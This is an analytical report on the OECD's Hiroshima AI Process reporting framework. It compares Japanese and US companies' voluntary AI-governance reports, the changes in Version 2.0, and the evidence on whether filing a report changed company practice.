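SoftBank comes closest to covering all seven points on the list. But the list is mostly about how a company organises its decisions, so a company could cover every point without reporting how often its chatbot gives a harmful answer. The researchers recognise this gap elsewhere and recommend adding quantitative measurements to the questionnaire.

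They also recommend separate guidance for model developers and deployers, examples of good answers, and a way to filter reports by company type and size. They want companies to disclose whether anyone has independently audited part of a report, who did so, when, and what they found. An audit would have been especially useful for claims such as Rakuten's that it had completed 48 risk assessments, which an auditor could check against the company's records.

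### Japanese and US reports

The Japanese reports are shorter than most of the US ones. The annex to the Brookings study gives these page counts:

| Country | Pages in each first-round report | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | ABEJA 10, NTT 12, Preferred Networks 13, Rakuten 14, SoftBank 15, Fujitsu 17, KDDI 17, Hitachi 18, NEC 18 | 15 |
| United States | Anthropic 10, West Lake Research & Education Service 13, Amazon 23, Google 28, OpenAI 30, Salesforce 34, Microsoft 60 | 28 |

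The longest Japanese report is shorter than five of the seven US reports. But Anthropic, which develops some of the most capable models, filed the same number of pages as ABEJA and a third as many as OpenAI, so page counts evidently depend on more than how much a company has to report.

Layout accounts for part of the difference. Each file repeats the OECD's questions, some of which run to a dozen lines. The first of KDDI's 17 pages contains little besides the company's name and the date. KDDI also gives the web address of its security policy under at least four answers.

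The answers on testing are a better guide to detail than the length of the reports. NTT, in a 12-page report, used about 40 words to say that it seeks outside red teaming for language models used by the public and has its own teams check retrieval systems before release. KDDI, in a 17-page report, used about 50 words to describe interviews by internal auditors and meetings of an advisory board, but its answer doesn't describe any test of a system.

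Fujitsu, whose report is also 17 pages long, answered the same question in about 140 words, most of which describe what its scanner and guardrail can do. It explained its method in more detail than NTT did, but gave no more information about whether a particular model was safe.

A short report can also link to fuller documents. About a third of the 24 reports used links extensively, according to Bogen and colleagues. Some companies used links to add detail to their answers, while others used them in place of answers. Larger firms with many public documents tended to link more. Some model developers gave short, uniform answers and linked to other documents for the details. The researchers do not name these developers, but this approach could explain why a leading developer's report is only ten pages long.

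A link to a long safety report may serve someone investigating one company better than a paragraph summarising it. But someone comparing 24 companies has to read all the linked documents, which the companies may later change or delete. The researchers therefore recommend that companies answer in the report itself, even if they have to copy text from elsewhere, and explain what each link contains.

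Links in the reports also do not always provide more evidence. Preferred Networks' links added detail about training data, but SoftBank's led to a safety benchmark without results for SoftBank's own models.

The US and Japanese companies that filed reports are also in different businesses. Most of the US companies develop large models or sell software and cloud services built around them, while the Japanese companies include three telecommunications companies and an industrial group. Bogen and colleagues found that enterprise technology companies filed detailed, technical reports describing dedicated AI safety teams and automated testing. Comparing Microsoft with Fujitsu or NEC would therefore be more informative than comparing the two national medians. Even then, the greater length of Microsoft's report (60 pages, compared with Fujitsu's 17) would not by itself show that Microsoft's systems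 are safer.

### Why the answers are hard to compare

Some companies told the OECD that they were unsure whether to write about the whole organisation or particular AI systems, and whether to answer as a developer or a deployer. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 reports covered company-wide practice, ten combined this with information on specific models, and one focused more on a model. Eight companies wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the rest mixed the two or took another approach.

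Corporate groups made the Japanese reports harder to compare, because NTT answered for all its subsidiaries and KDDI answered partly for itself and partly for ELYZA. A reader who compares KDDI's testing with SoftBank's is comparing a telecommunications company's planning review with red teaming of language models.

The companies also use important terms differently. NEC's "independent external testing" and Hitachi's "third-party organization" can both refer to colleagues in the same corporate group, whereas NTT's "third-party red team testing" seems to mean testing by outsiders. A table with a column for independent testing could show the same answer for all three. Each company also decides for itself what counts as an "incident" or "high risk".

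Participants in the OECD framework asked for a shared glossary. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications offers domestic companies a guide that explains the purpose of each question, how to approach it and what an answer can include. The guide could make future Japanese reports more alike, but companies in other countries may read the same questions differently.

Combined questions are another cause. In one question, the OECD asked whether companies publish documentation on their advanced systems, how often they update it, how they treat new releases and which of five kinds of information it includes. The answers hardly overlap:

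- SoftBank cited its model cards and repeated three of the five kinds of information almost word for word. It left out the results of red teaming.
- KDDI described its terms of use.
- NEC listed corporate policies and said that its detailed rules were confidential.
- Fujitsu listed what it clarifies with customers in the contract process.
- NTT said it gives customers the test results for retrieval systems.

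All five companies wrote something relevant, but readers have to use what the companies left out to infer which of them publish red-teaming results.

The OECD's narrower question about how often companies review their security measures worked much better. KDDI and Fujitsu said at least once a year, and NTT said at least once a year and after every vulnerability report. NEC holds a review meeting twice a year. SoftBank said only "regularly", which is clearly vaguer than the other four answers. The question made clear what kind of answer was needed without limiting what the companies could say.

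Finally, companies chose how much detail to give. Many questions were phrased as "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer truthfully with a general statement. When the OECD asked whether companies had a programme to detect insider threats, SoftBank replied "We have one" and NTT answered in a single sentence, while NEC explained that its system detects risky behaviour and issues alerts. SoftBank's and NTT's shorter answers still fully answered the question.

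### The case for a flexible questionnaire

The OECD cannot require anyone to answer. If it demanded error rates from every filer, a company that only installs other companies' models might have none to give, and a company with poor results might not file. An incomplete report is more useful to a customer or researcher than no report. Flexibility also lets ABEJA and Microsoft use the same questionnaire without inventing answers to questions that do not apply to them.

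According to the OECD, participants also strongly objected to rankings because they could penalise honesty and deter companies from taking part. Preferred Networks, for example, admitted that it was only considering red teaming for its language models. A crude ranking might place it below a company that wrote vaguely about "appropriate safety tests", which would give Preferred Networks a reason to be vaguer in its next report.

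The argument is strongest against requiring companies to publish results and against public scores. It is a much weaker defence of leaving terms undefined, because NEC could explain what it meant by "independent" without having to hire outside testers or publish their findings.

Flexibility also has drawbacks for companies. Some people told Bogen and colleagues that an open form takes longer because staff have to decide what to include and how to present it. This can discourage small companies in particular. A company with strong practices also gains less from filing if customers cannot distinguish its report from a weaker one. But companies may resist closer comparison because it could expose their own gaps.

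Version 2.0's much more rigid structure evidently did not drive companies away in large numbers. The OECD had published 35 second-round reports by the end of November 2026, compared with 25 in the first round. But the increase does not show that companies prefer tick-boxes, because the OECD had also opened the framework to more kinds of organisation and collected pledges from more than 50 organisations.

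### What Version 2.0 makes easier to compare

IT-Online reported that at the launch of Version 2.0, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, stressed that the new process would be easier for smaller companies. Making reports easier to complete can also make them less detailed, because ticking a box takes less time than writing a paragraph but provides less information.

The effect varies across the eight subjects in the comparison of the Japanese reports:

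| Subject | What a company can report in Version 2.0 | Easier to compare than before? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | A tick for having an internal classification, with no need to name the levels | Slightly |
| Tests of AI behaviour | Separate ticks for red teaming, adversarial testing and benchmarks | Yes, if companies understand the terms in the same way |
| Outside testers | A tick for independent third-party red teaming, and whether a national AI safety institute took part | Yes, although "independent" has no definition |
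| Test results | A tick for publishing a summary, followed by a link to it | Yes |
| Number of incidents | No question | No |
| Public incident reports | A tick for sharing information publicly, which may concern risks or weaknesses instead | No, it is harder |
| Reward programme | A separate tick for paid rewards | Yes |
| Provenance marking | Yes or no, then the kind of marking | Yes |

The change to how companies report test results may be the most useful. A company that ticks the box for a published summary of red-teaming results now has to link to the summary, so readers can check whether it contains a result. In 2025, readers could not always tell whether a company was claiming to publish results.

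It is still only partly clear what each answer covers. Companies now declare their roles, but they can tick more than one and don't have to say which role each answer refers to. For several questions, the OECD also tells companies to tick a measure if it applies to "any" of their AI technologies or products. A company that publishes safety results for one of its 40 AI products would therefore tick the same box as a company that publishes them for all 40. For groups such as NTT and Hitachi, a tick could apply to only a small part of the business.

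The OECD still combines some questions. It asks whether a company publishes documentation on its advanced systems and whether non-technical readers can understand it, but provides only one set of yes, no and not applicable boxes for both. A company that publishes only highly technical papers has no obvious correct answer. The new question on release decisions is a great improvement in content, but a company has to describe the decision-maker, the evidence, the limits of its measurements, the approvals and the safeguards in one open field, and could easily omit one of them.

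Companies can also avoid some of the new structure. They may describe their approach to the security of testing and to cybersecurity in general under "Other" instead of using the boxes. This helps companies with an unusual set-up, but it also lets companies write general paragraphs again, as in 2025. The form also has few places to separate plans from present practice. One is the follow-up on telling users that they are dealing with AI, where a company can explain that a measure is still planned or in testing.

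Bogen and colleagues recommended a core set of questions that would stay the same, so that reports could be compared over time. The OECD instead changed most of the wording at once. This change makes second-round reports easier to compare with one another but harder to compare with first-round reports.

### Risks and the measures against them

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes a more basic criticism. It found that 32 of the world's 100 largest companies by market value did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. The study covered 539 public documents from those 100 companies and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. The researchers checked each company's documents for 24 kinds of AI risk, using a language model to classify passages and people to review the results.

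The study also has an exploratory part on mitigations, or measures that reduce a risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one, but they rarely linked a measure to a particular risk. Saeri and colleagues argue that an outsider cannot judge whether a measure is adequate without that link. For example, red teaming for leaks of personal data may do nothing to reduce false medical advice.

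They consider Version 2.0 better than the original, citing its structured questions, its treatment of different roles and its questions on AI agents. But they point out that the OECD still does not ask companies which AI risks they face or which measures address each risk, so a company could describe its whole process without naming any risks.

The form supports this criticism. A company could tick the boxes for an internal classification of risks, internal red teaming and incident reports. In the table of practices for each stage of a system's life, it could write "checklist" beside planning and "security test" beside verification. Readers would know that the company looks for risks, but not whether it checks for biased loan decisions, dangerous instructions or made-up prices.

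The OECD comes closest to asking about this in its question on thresholds for severe risks, where companies "may also describe" situations in which their systems could pose an unreasonable or intolerable risk. Some will presumably do so, but the description is optional and covers only the most severe risks, so an ordinary error that affects thousands of customers might not qualify.

Some Japanese companies already linked risks to measures in scattered answers in 2025. NTT linked hallucinations to user warnings and system restrictions, and NEC linked copyright infringement by image generators to a change in its internal policy. These answers are brief, but they show that companies can name a risk and a response without giving away secrets. A form could ask for several such pairs, along with evidence that each measure works.

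Saeri and colleagues propose three levels of reporting. All large companies would report on a small set of common risks, such as cyberattacks that use AI. Companies in sectors exposed to other risks would report on those too, and each company would also report on risks that come with its role in developing or using AI. For example, Rakuten might have to report on fraud because it offers financial services, while a company that deploys AI agents would report on the risks of several agents interacting.

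Companies could draw on documents they already have. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to list every control in the standard and justify including or leaving out each one, so SoftBank should have such a list for its certified service. Publishing part of it would give readers more information than another general description of a review meeting.

The study is limited as evidence about the OECD framework because its figures come from companies' public documents in early 2026, not from second-round reports, and the criticism of Version 2.0 is based on the form's wording. Companies could do more than the form requires by naming their risks in the open fields. The OECD's next analysis could show whether many did.

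There is no official comparison yet of the eight Japanese reports in the second round like the one from September 2025, because companies have until 15 January 2027 to be included in the new analysis.

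## Whether reporting changed what the companies do

Even a vague report can be worth writing if answering the OECD's questions leads the company to correct something. Eight of the nine Japanese companies from the first round have described the experience, either in a handbook for future filers or at a public event in Tokyo. Several say reporting helped their departments work together. Only SoftBank names a change to its own rules, and none of the eight says reporting led to a new safety test or prevented harm.

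### Four possible effects

Imagine a travel company whose chatbot sometimes misstates the refund rules. To answer the OECD's question about incident records, an employee has to ask colleagues in other departments. Her work could have four effects, and each needs different evidence:

| Effect | In the example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting existing information | She finds that the call centre keeps a list of complaints about the chatbot | An account of how the company prepared its answers |
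| Better coordination | The call centre starts sending the list to the developers | A meeting or procedure that continues after the company has filed |
| A changed rule or test | Developers must test 50 refund questions before each release | Dated versions of the rule, and a record of why the company changed it |
| Less harm | Fewer travellers lose money | Error rates before and after, compared with similar companies that did not file |

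One effect does not guarantee the next, because the developers might receive the list and ignore it, or test the 50 questions and miss the most important one.

Reducing harm is the hardest effect to prove. Saeri and colleagues cite research on the United Kingdom, which required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. Those companies then cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The comparison is essential because emissions might have fallen anyway.

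A similar study of AI could count a chatbot's wrong answers about refunds per 100,000 conversations. If the rate fell from 20 to 14 at companies that filed reports and from 20 to 15 at similar companies that did not, reporting could explain only about 1 of the 6 fewer wrong answers. Nobody can do this calculation for the Japanese companies, because none of their reports contains such a rate. Incident counts would be a poor substitute, because a company that starts listening to complaints will record more incidents even if its chatbot improves.

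### The University of Tokyo interviews

The most systematic evidence on the other three effects comes from interviews led by Arisa Ema, who studies AI governance at the University of Tokyo. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) approached all 19 organisations that had filed by the end of April 2025 and interviewed 11 of them.

All seven Japanese companies that had filed by then agreed to be interviewed, as did Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Eight organisations, including Anthropic and a Korean school, did not take part, some because they never replied. A later set of slides, *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), also includes thanks to Anthropic for its cooperation, so a twelfth interview may have followed.

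The researchers held the interviews online in April and May 2025, within weeks of the first reports, and gave each company about 30 to 45 minutes. Each company sent one or two people, usually those who had drafted its answers. They spoke as individuals, and the researchers promised them anonymity. Some sessions included several companies, which may have made people less willing to admit problems in front of competitors. Some interviews ended before the researchers had asked all their questions.

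The published examples of questions cover:

- which parts of the framework were useful in practice, and which needed improvement;
- whether outsiders could verify the answers;
- what incentives and support companies needed;
- whom the company was writing for, and how much it should disclose about risks;
- how the framework should fit with Japan's AI bill, which parliament was then debating.

None of these example questions is about whether the company had changed a rule, a test or a product. The study reports no such changes, but this is only weak evidence that there were none, even though an interviewee could have mentioned one when discussing benefits.

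On 3 June 2025 the researchers presented their findings at a meeting in Tokyo. Most of the interviewees attended, along with government officials, academics and staff from Japan AISI. The researchers also showed a sample ranking of the reports, and some participants strongly objected to it.

### Why companies took part

The interviewees had five audiences in mind:

- **International bodies:** companies wanted to show that they followed emerging global norms.
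- **Governments and regulators:** companies wanted to explain their risk management and influence future rules.
- **Business customers and technical partners:** companies wanted to provide information for purchasing decisions and checks on suppliers.
- **The public, including shareholders and job-seeking students:** companies wanted to build trust and a good reputation.
- **Their own employees:** companies wanted a shared understanding of AI governance.

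Only the last of these motives is directly about how the company works. The researchers do not say how many companies had each motive, although they write that "many" described internal benefits.

Three Japanese companies explained their reasons for taking part at the Tokyo event on 27 November 2025, according to the University of Tokyo. Miho Naganuma of NEC said the company expected the framework to match future Japanese policy and wanted industry to have a say in it. NEC also wanted a common language for explaining its governance in different countries. SoftBank saw the framework as a direct response to the problem of AI transparency. Naohiro Furukawa of ABEJA said an invitation from Ema had been a key reason.

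### Who wrote the answers, and what approval cost

Some companies mostly rearranged information they had already published, while others had to collect new data and write new documents. Ema and colleagues don't say how many staff hours or how much money the reporting took. They report that several Japanese companies found it hard to coordinate the departments involved and explain the process to them.

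Ema and colleagues add in their slides that Japanese companies in particular had difficulty getting internal approval. The work also coincided with the end of the Japanese financial year in March. Some practices had never been written down, or had been recorded only in a form unsuitable for outsiders. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the communications ministry, acknowledged at the Tokyo event that reporting in English was a considerable burden for Japanese companies.

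The OECD's estimate of three to four hours seems low for a large group. At Fujitsu, Momoko Hosono had to coordinate the research division, the departments responsible for ethics, quality and security, and offices abroad, and reconcile their different priorities. At ABEJA, by contrast, Furukawa had been the only person responsible for AI governance since 2020.

KDDI used generative AI to write a first draft more quickly. Its coordinator, Koichi Takagi, replaced "your organization" in each question with the company's name and had tools such as ChatGPT answer from public sources. Staff then checked the drafts, consulted colleagues and obtained executives' approval.

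Drafting from public sources with an AI tool saved time and avoided giving the tool confidential information. But such a draft leaves out unpublished tests and incidents unless somebody adds them. Takagi said the framework requires companies to reorganise information they have already disclosed. The questionnaire does not limit answers to that information, and other companies collected new information for theirs.

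### Benefits the companies named

The handbook by Ema and colleagues and the Tokyo event provide named accounts, unlike the anonymous interviews. The table below gives the main effects that each Japanese company described inside its own organisation:

| Company | What it said | Closest effect |
|---|---|---|
| KDDI | It could review and organise its progress objectively | Collecting information |
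| ABEJA | Furukawa noticed points he had "previously overlooked" | Collecting information |
| Preferred Networks | Business teams gained clear material for clients, and staff became more aware of governance | Collecting information and coordination |
| Rakuten | Departments developed a shared vocabulary; staff saw that they could adapt existing IT controls to AI | Coordination |
| NTT | Taking part in international work made the group's own efforts more cohesive | Coordination |
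| Fujitsu | It built a structure linking departments and was using the results in their operations | Coordination, with a general claim of change |
| SoftBank | It improved training in AI ethics and refined its rules for using generative AI | A changed rule |
| NEC | It spoke about its motives | None described |

Each company had one minute at the event, and the moderator assigned the subjects. NEC, SoftBank and ABEJA spoke about motives; NTT, Rakuten and Microsoft about benefits; and Fujitsu and KDDI about how they had organised the work. This partly explains the gaps in the table. NEC, for example, may have benefited in ways it had no time to mention.

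ABEJA and Rakuten describe the first step towards a change, but Furukawa did not say which points he had overlooked or what he did about them, and Rakuten did not name any IT control it had since extended to AI.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also publishes feedback from filers, but only in one sentence. The ministry writes that participants reported "several internal benefits", which it interprets as evidence that the framework helps organisations build capacity and coordinate. It refers readers to the OECD's 2025 analysis for details. The OECD reports that several participants had clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams.

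The interviews, the handbook, the event and the OECD's analysis draw largely on the same companies, so their agreement is encouraging but confirms less than agreement between independent sources would. In many cases, the person describing the benefits had also led the work and may have had to justify it to colleagues.

All the companies were volunteers describing themselves, and the researchers had no comparison group of similar companies that had not filed. The researchers were also involved in promoting the framework. They proposed a publicity campaign for it and wrote a handbook to help companies join, and Ema had invited ABEJA herself. However, they recorded plenty of criticism, including complaints about unclear and repetitive questions.

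Timing also limits the evidence. A few weeks after filing, an employee could know whether departments had talked to each other, but a large company would hardly have had time to approve and apply a new testing rule. The November accounts are better evidence of such changes because they came about seven months after most of the reports, though ABEJA had filed only that month.

### SoftBank's training and rules

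Of these accounts, only SoftBank's mentions a specific change to a rule. In the handbook by Ema and colleagues, Kenji Urano of SoftBank credits "participation in HAIP" with better training in AI ethics and "refined operational rules for generative AI". He also says preparing the report deepened understanding of AI ethics in the company.

Preparing the report plausibly contributed. SoftBank's AI Governance Promotion Office led the work and compared the company's AI principles with the code of conduct. That comparison could easily have exposed a gap in a rule or training course.

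But Urano does not say which rule changed, when, or what the old version allowed. "Participation" may also cover more than the report, because SoftBank had joined a group of companies and organisations that support the Hiroshima process. A large company would probably have updated its training and rules for generative AI in 2025 anyway. The claim would be much stronger if it included the old and new rules, with dates, and explained which OECD question had prompted the change.

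Microsoft named another lasting change, saying it had set up reusable processes for future transparency reports. These make the next report easier to write but do not necessarily affect how Microsoft manages risk.

### What a difference between two reports can show

A company's answer may differ between its first and second reports because the company changed its practice, the OECD changed the question, a different employee wrote the answer, or the answer covers a different part of the corporate group.

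Changes in practice are easiest to identify where a company clearly answered "no" in 2025. NTT, KDDI, NEC and Hitachi all said that they had no reward programme, so if one of them reported paid rewards in 2026, it would very probably have started a programme in between. Fujitsu and Rakuten said in 2025 that they did not use provenance marking, so if either later reported using it, the practice would probably be new.

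A ticked box in 2026 is much weaker evidence of a change if the company's 2025 report didn't mention the practice, as Fujitsu's didn't mention reward programmes. An omission in 2026 can also be misleading. Version 2.0 no longer includes a question that names harmful bias, so NEC could still be using its bias dataset even if its second report left it out.

NTT's September 2025 update allows a cleaner comparison because the company answered the same questionnaire twice. It improved several answers, but every measure it had first reported as planned was still reported as planned. Five months is a short time for a group of that size to put plans into practice.

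Ema and colleagues pointed out in November 2025 that once a company updated its report, readers could no longer see the earlier version. They proposed that the OECD keep old versions and add a field for companies to explain what had changed. The field would help readers tell new practices from new wording, though they would still be relying on the company's own account.

### Other reasons for a company to change

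Even a proven change in practice might have nothing to do with the report. Japanese rules changed several times between the two rounds:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Japan publishes its AI Guidelines for Business |
| June 2024 | The EU adopts its AI Act |
| March 2025 | Japan revises the guidelines |
| April 2025 | Seven Japanese companies file their first reports |
| June 2025 | Japan promulgates its AI Promotion Act |
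| September 2025 | The AI Promotion Act takes full effect |
| November 2025 | Hitachi and ABEJA file their first reports |
| March 2026 | Japan revises the guidelines again |
| Second and third quarters of 2026 | Six of the nine companies file again |

The AI Promotion Act supports the development and use of AI and deals with its risks. Ema summarises it in slides from July 2025, *HAIP報告枠組みの全体概要と参加企業へのインタビュー結果報告* (江間, 2025). Under Article 13, the government prepares guidelines in line with international norms. Under Article 16, it studies cases in which improper AI development or use has violated people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice. The Act has no penalties, but companies need to cooperate when the government gathers information or investigates. This requirement could lead a company to keep better incident records, whether or not it had filed a Hiroshima Process report.

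The AI Guidelines for Business could affect what companies do more directly than reporting. Several Japanese companies told the OECD that they based their risk categories or checklists on these voluntary guidelines, so they have a reason to update them when the government revises the guidelines. A reader who compared only the two OECD reports might mistakenly attribute such changes to the OECD questionnaire.

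The EU's AI Act is the obvious cause of some of the companies' rules. Fujitsu, for example, now says it abandons any system that the Act would prohibit. The OECD questionnaire is a much less likely cause of that rule because it doesn't prohibit anything.

Customers can also demand changes. Preferred Networks says that some of its clients value strong AI risk management, and that reporting through a recognised international framework helped to earn their trust. But a bank might require a supplier to test its chatbot before signing a contract, and if the supplier later described that test to the OECD, the reporting would not have caused the test.

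These causes are hard to separate from reporting because they also affect which companies file. NEC joined partly because it expected the framework to match future Japanese policy. A company that expects new rules has a reason to both file a report and improve its governance, so it could do both without the report causing the improvement. The causes can also work together, for example if a new guideline gives a company a reason to act and the questionnaire helps it find what is missing.

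### Who uses the reports

Reporting would have more influence if a regulator, buyer or investor acted on what companies wrote. There is little evidence so far that any have done so in Japan.

Ema explained at the University of Tokyo event that filing a report does not in itself satisfy the AI Promotion Act, but said it could help companies work out what information they might have to disclose. In her July slides, she had suggested that the framework could in effect become Japan's standard for AI disclosure.

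Ema's slides describe Article 13 as a task for the government, whereas the handbook says that the article and related provisions make businesses responsible for transparency and accountability. The handbook also says that the government planned to align its guidelines with the Hiroshima process, though it could do this by drawing on the G7's code, without using any company's report.

Officials were still working on the guidelines in November 2025, so these accounts do not show how the government uses the reports now. After an event in Vancouver that July, Japan AISI had listed consistency with national laws as one of the framework's remaining challenges.

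The evidence on procurement consists of proposals. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues suggested that governments and large buyers consider giving credit for meaningful reports. No record shows any of the eight companies at the Tokyo event naming a public contract that depended on its report. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Canada's government lists the framework as a resource in a toolkit for small businesses that adopt AI. That may bring the reports more readers, but it gives the companies that file them no advantage in bidding for contracts.

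Muneki Nemoto of NTT said that inquiries from institutional investors in Japan and abroad had increased as the company spoke publicly about its work. He didn't say how many inquiries there were, whether the investors had read the report or whether any had made a decision because of it. In the earlier interviews, one person said that recognition from investors could become a strong driving force, which suggests that it was not one yet.

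### The case for voluntary reporting

Supporters can plausibly argue that reporting changes what companies do. AI risks cross departments, and the questionnaire gives one employee a reason to ask all of them about their practices. Some of these practices had never been written down. Documenting them is an improvement because new employees can then follow them and auditors can check them. If the company reports every year, someone has to explain why any plan from the previous year has not been carried out.

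Publishing a report puts pressure on a company, because colleagues, customers and journalists can quote its statements back to it and competitors can copy its good practices. Ema calls a report one of the necessary conditions for earning trust. The flexible, voluntary format also lets companies admit gaps, as Preferred Networks did on red teaming, with less fear of punishment.

The history of climate reporting suggests that voluntary disclosure can lead to mandatory reporting. According to Saeri and colleagues, companies first reported emissions inconsistently. A common framework followed in 2017, and regulators later based mandatory standards on it. The Hiroshima framework could help governments write similar standards for AI by showing which questions companies can answer.

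Six of the nine Japanese companies voluntarily filed again in 2026. This is some evidence that reporting has become a habit, but two reports are too few to establish that, and the OECD had actively collected pledges for the second round.

### The case that reporting repackages existing policy

Critics who doubt that reporting changed what companies do can point to how companies prepared the reports. KDDI could produce first drafts from public material within seconds. The handbook advises companies to collect existing documents first and assumes that companies ready to report already have much of their AI governance in place. Ema likewise described filers as companies that had already set up their governance and now needed to explain it to society.

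The main structures described in these companies' first reports existed before the questionnaire opened. KDDI adopted its AI principles in 2021, SoftBank set up its ethics committee in April 2024, and NTT introduced its risk levels that June.

Companies also face few consequences for a weak report, because the OECD does not check the content and companies resist being ranked. Ema and colleagues wanted journalists, researchers and civil society to detect deceptive claims, and government agencies and courts to act against them. But outsiders can seldom catch a false claim about an internal checklist, so an unchecked report may lead customers to trust a company more than it deserves.

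Bogen and colleagues warn that observers and companies may come to see the reports as "one more compliance effort or public relations exercise". They found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the framework filed in the first round. Many of these organisations, which knew the framework best, evidently saw too little reason to take part, at least at first.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group, wants binding law. In a June 2025 statement to the G7, quoted in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, it called the reports "a meaningful step" towards accountability but argued that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". The British emissions result fits this argument, because it came from a legal duty to report a measurable quantity. The Hiroshima framework imposes no such duty and has no common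 measure of harm.

### Where the evidence points

Both cases can be partly right, since a company can reuse old policies in its report and still discover that two departments define "incident" differently. The company accounts support the view that reporting helped coordination. Rakuten, Fujitsu and NTT each describe this benefit differently, and none had much to gain from inventing such a modest one. The accounts do not show whether the cooperation continued after the reports were finished.

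The evidence on rules and tests favours the critics. After seven months, SoftBank's brief statement was the only specific claim of a changed rule, and the company might have made the same changes without reporting. The accounts contain no evidence on whether reporting affected harm.

This judgement covers a short period, and nobody systematically asked what had changed during it. Interviews with the six companies that filed twice could provide much better evidence, especially if researchers also interviewed similar companies that had never filed. Furukawa could already help by saying which points he had overlooked at ABEJA and what he did about them.
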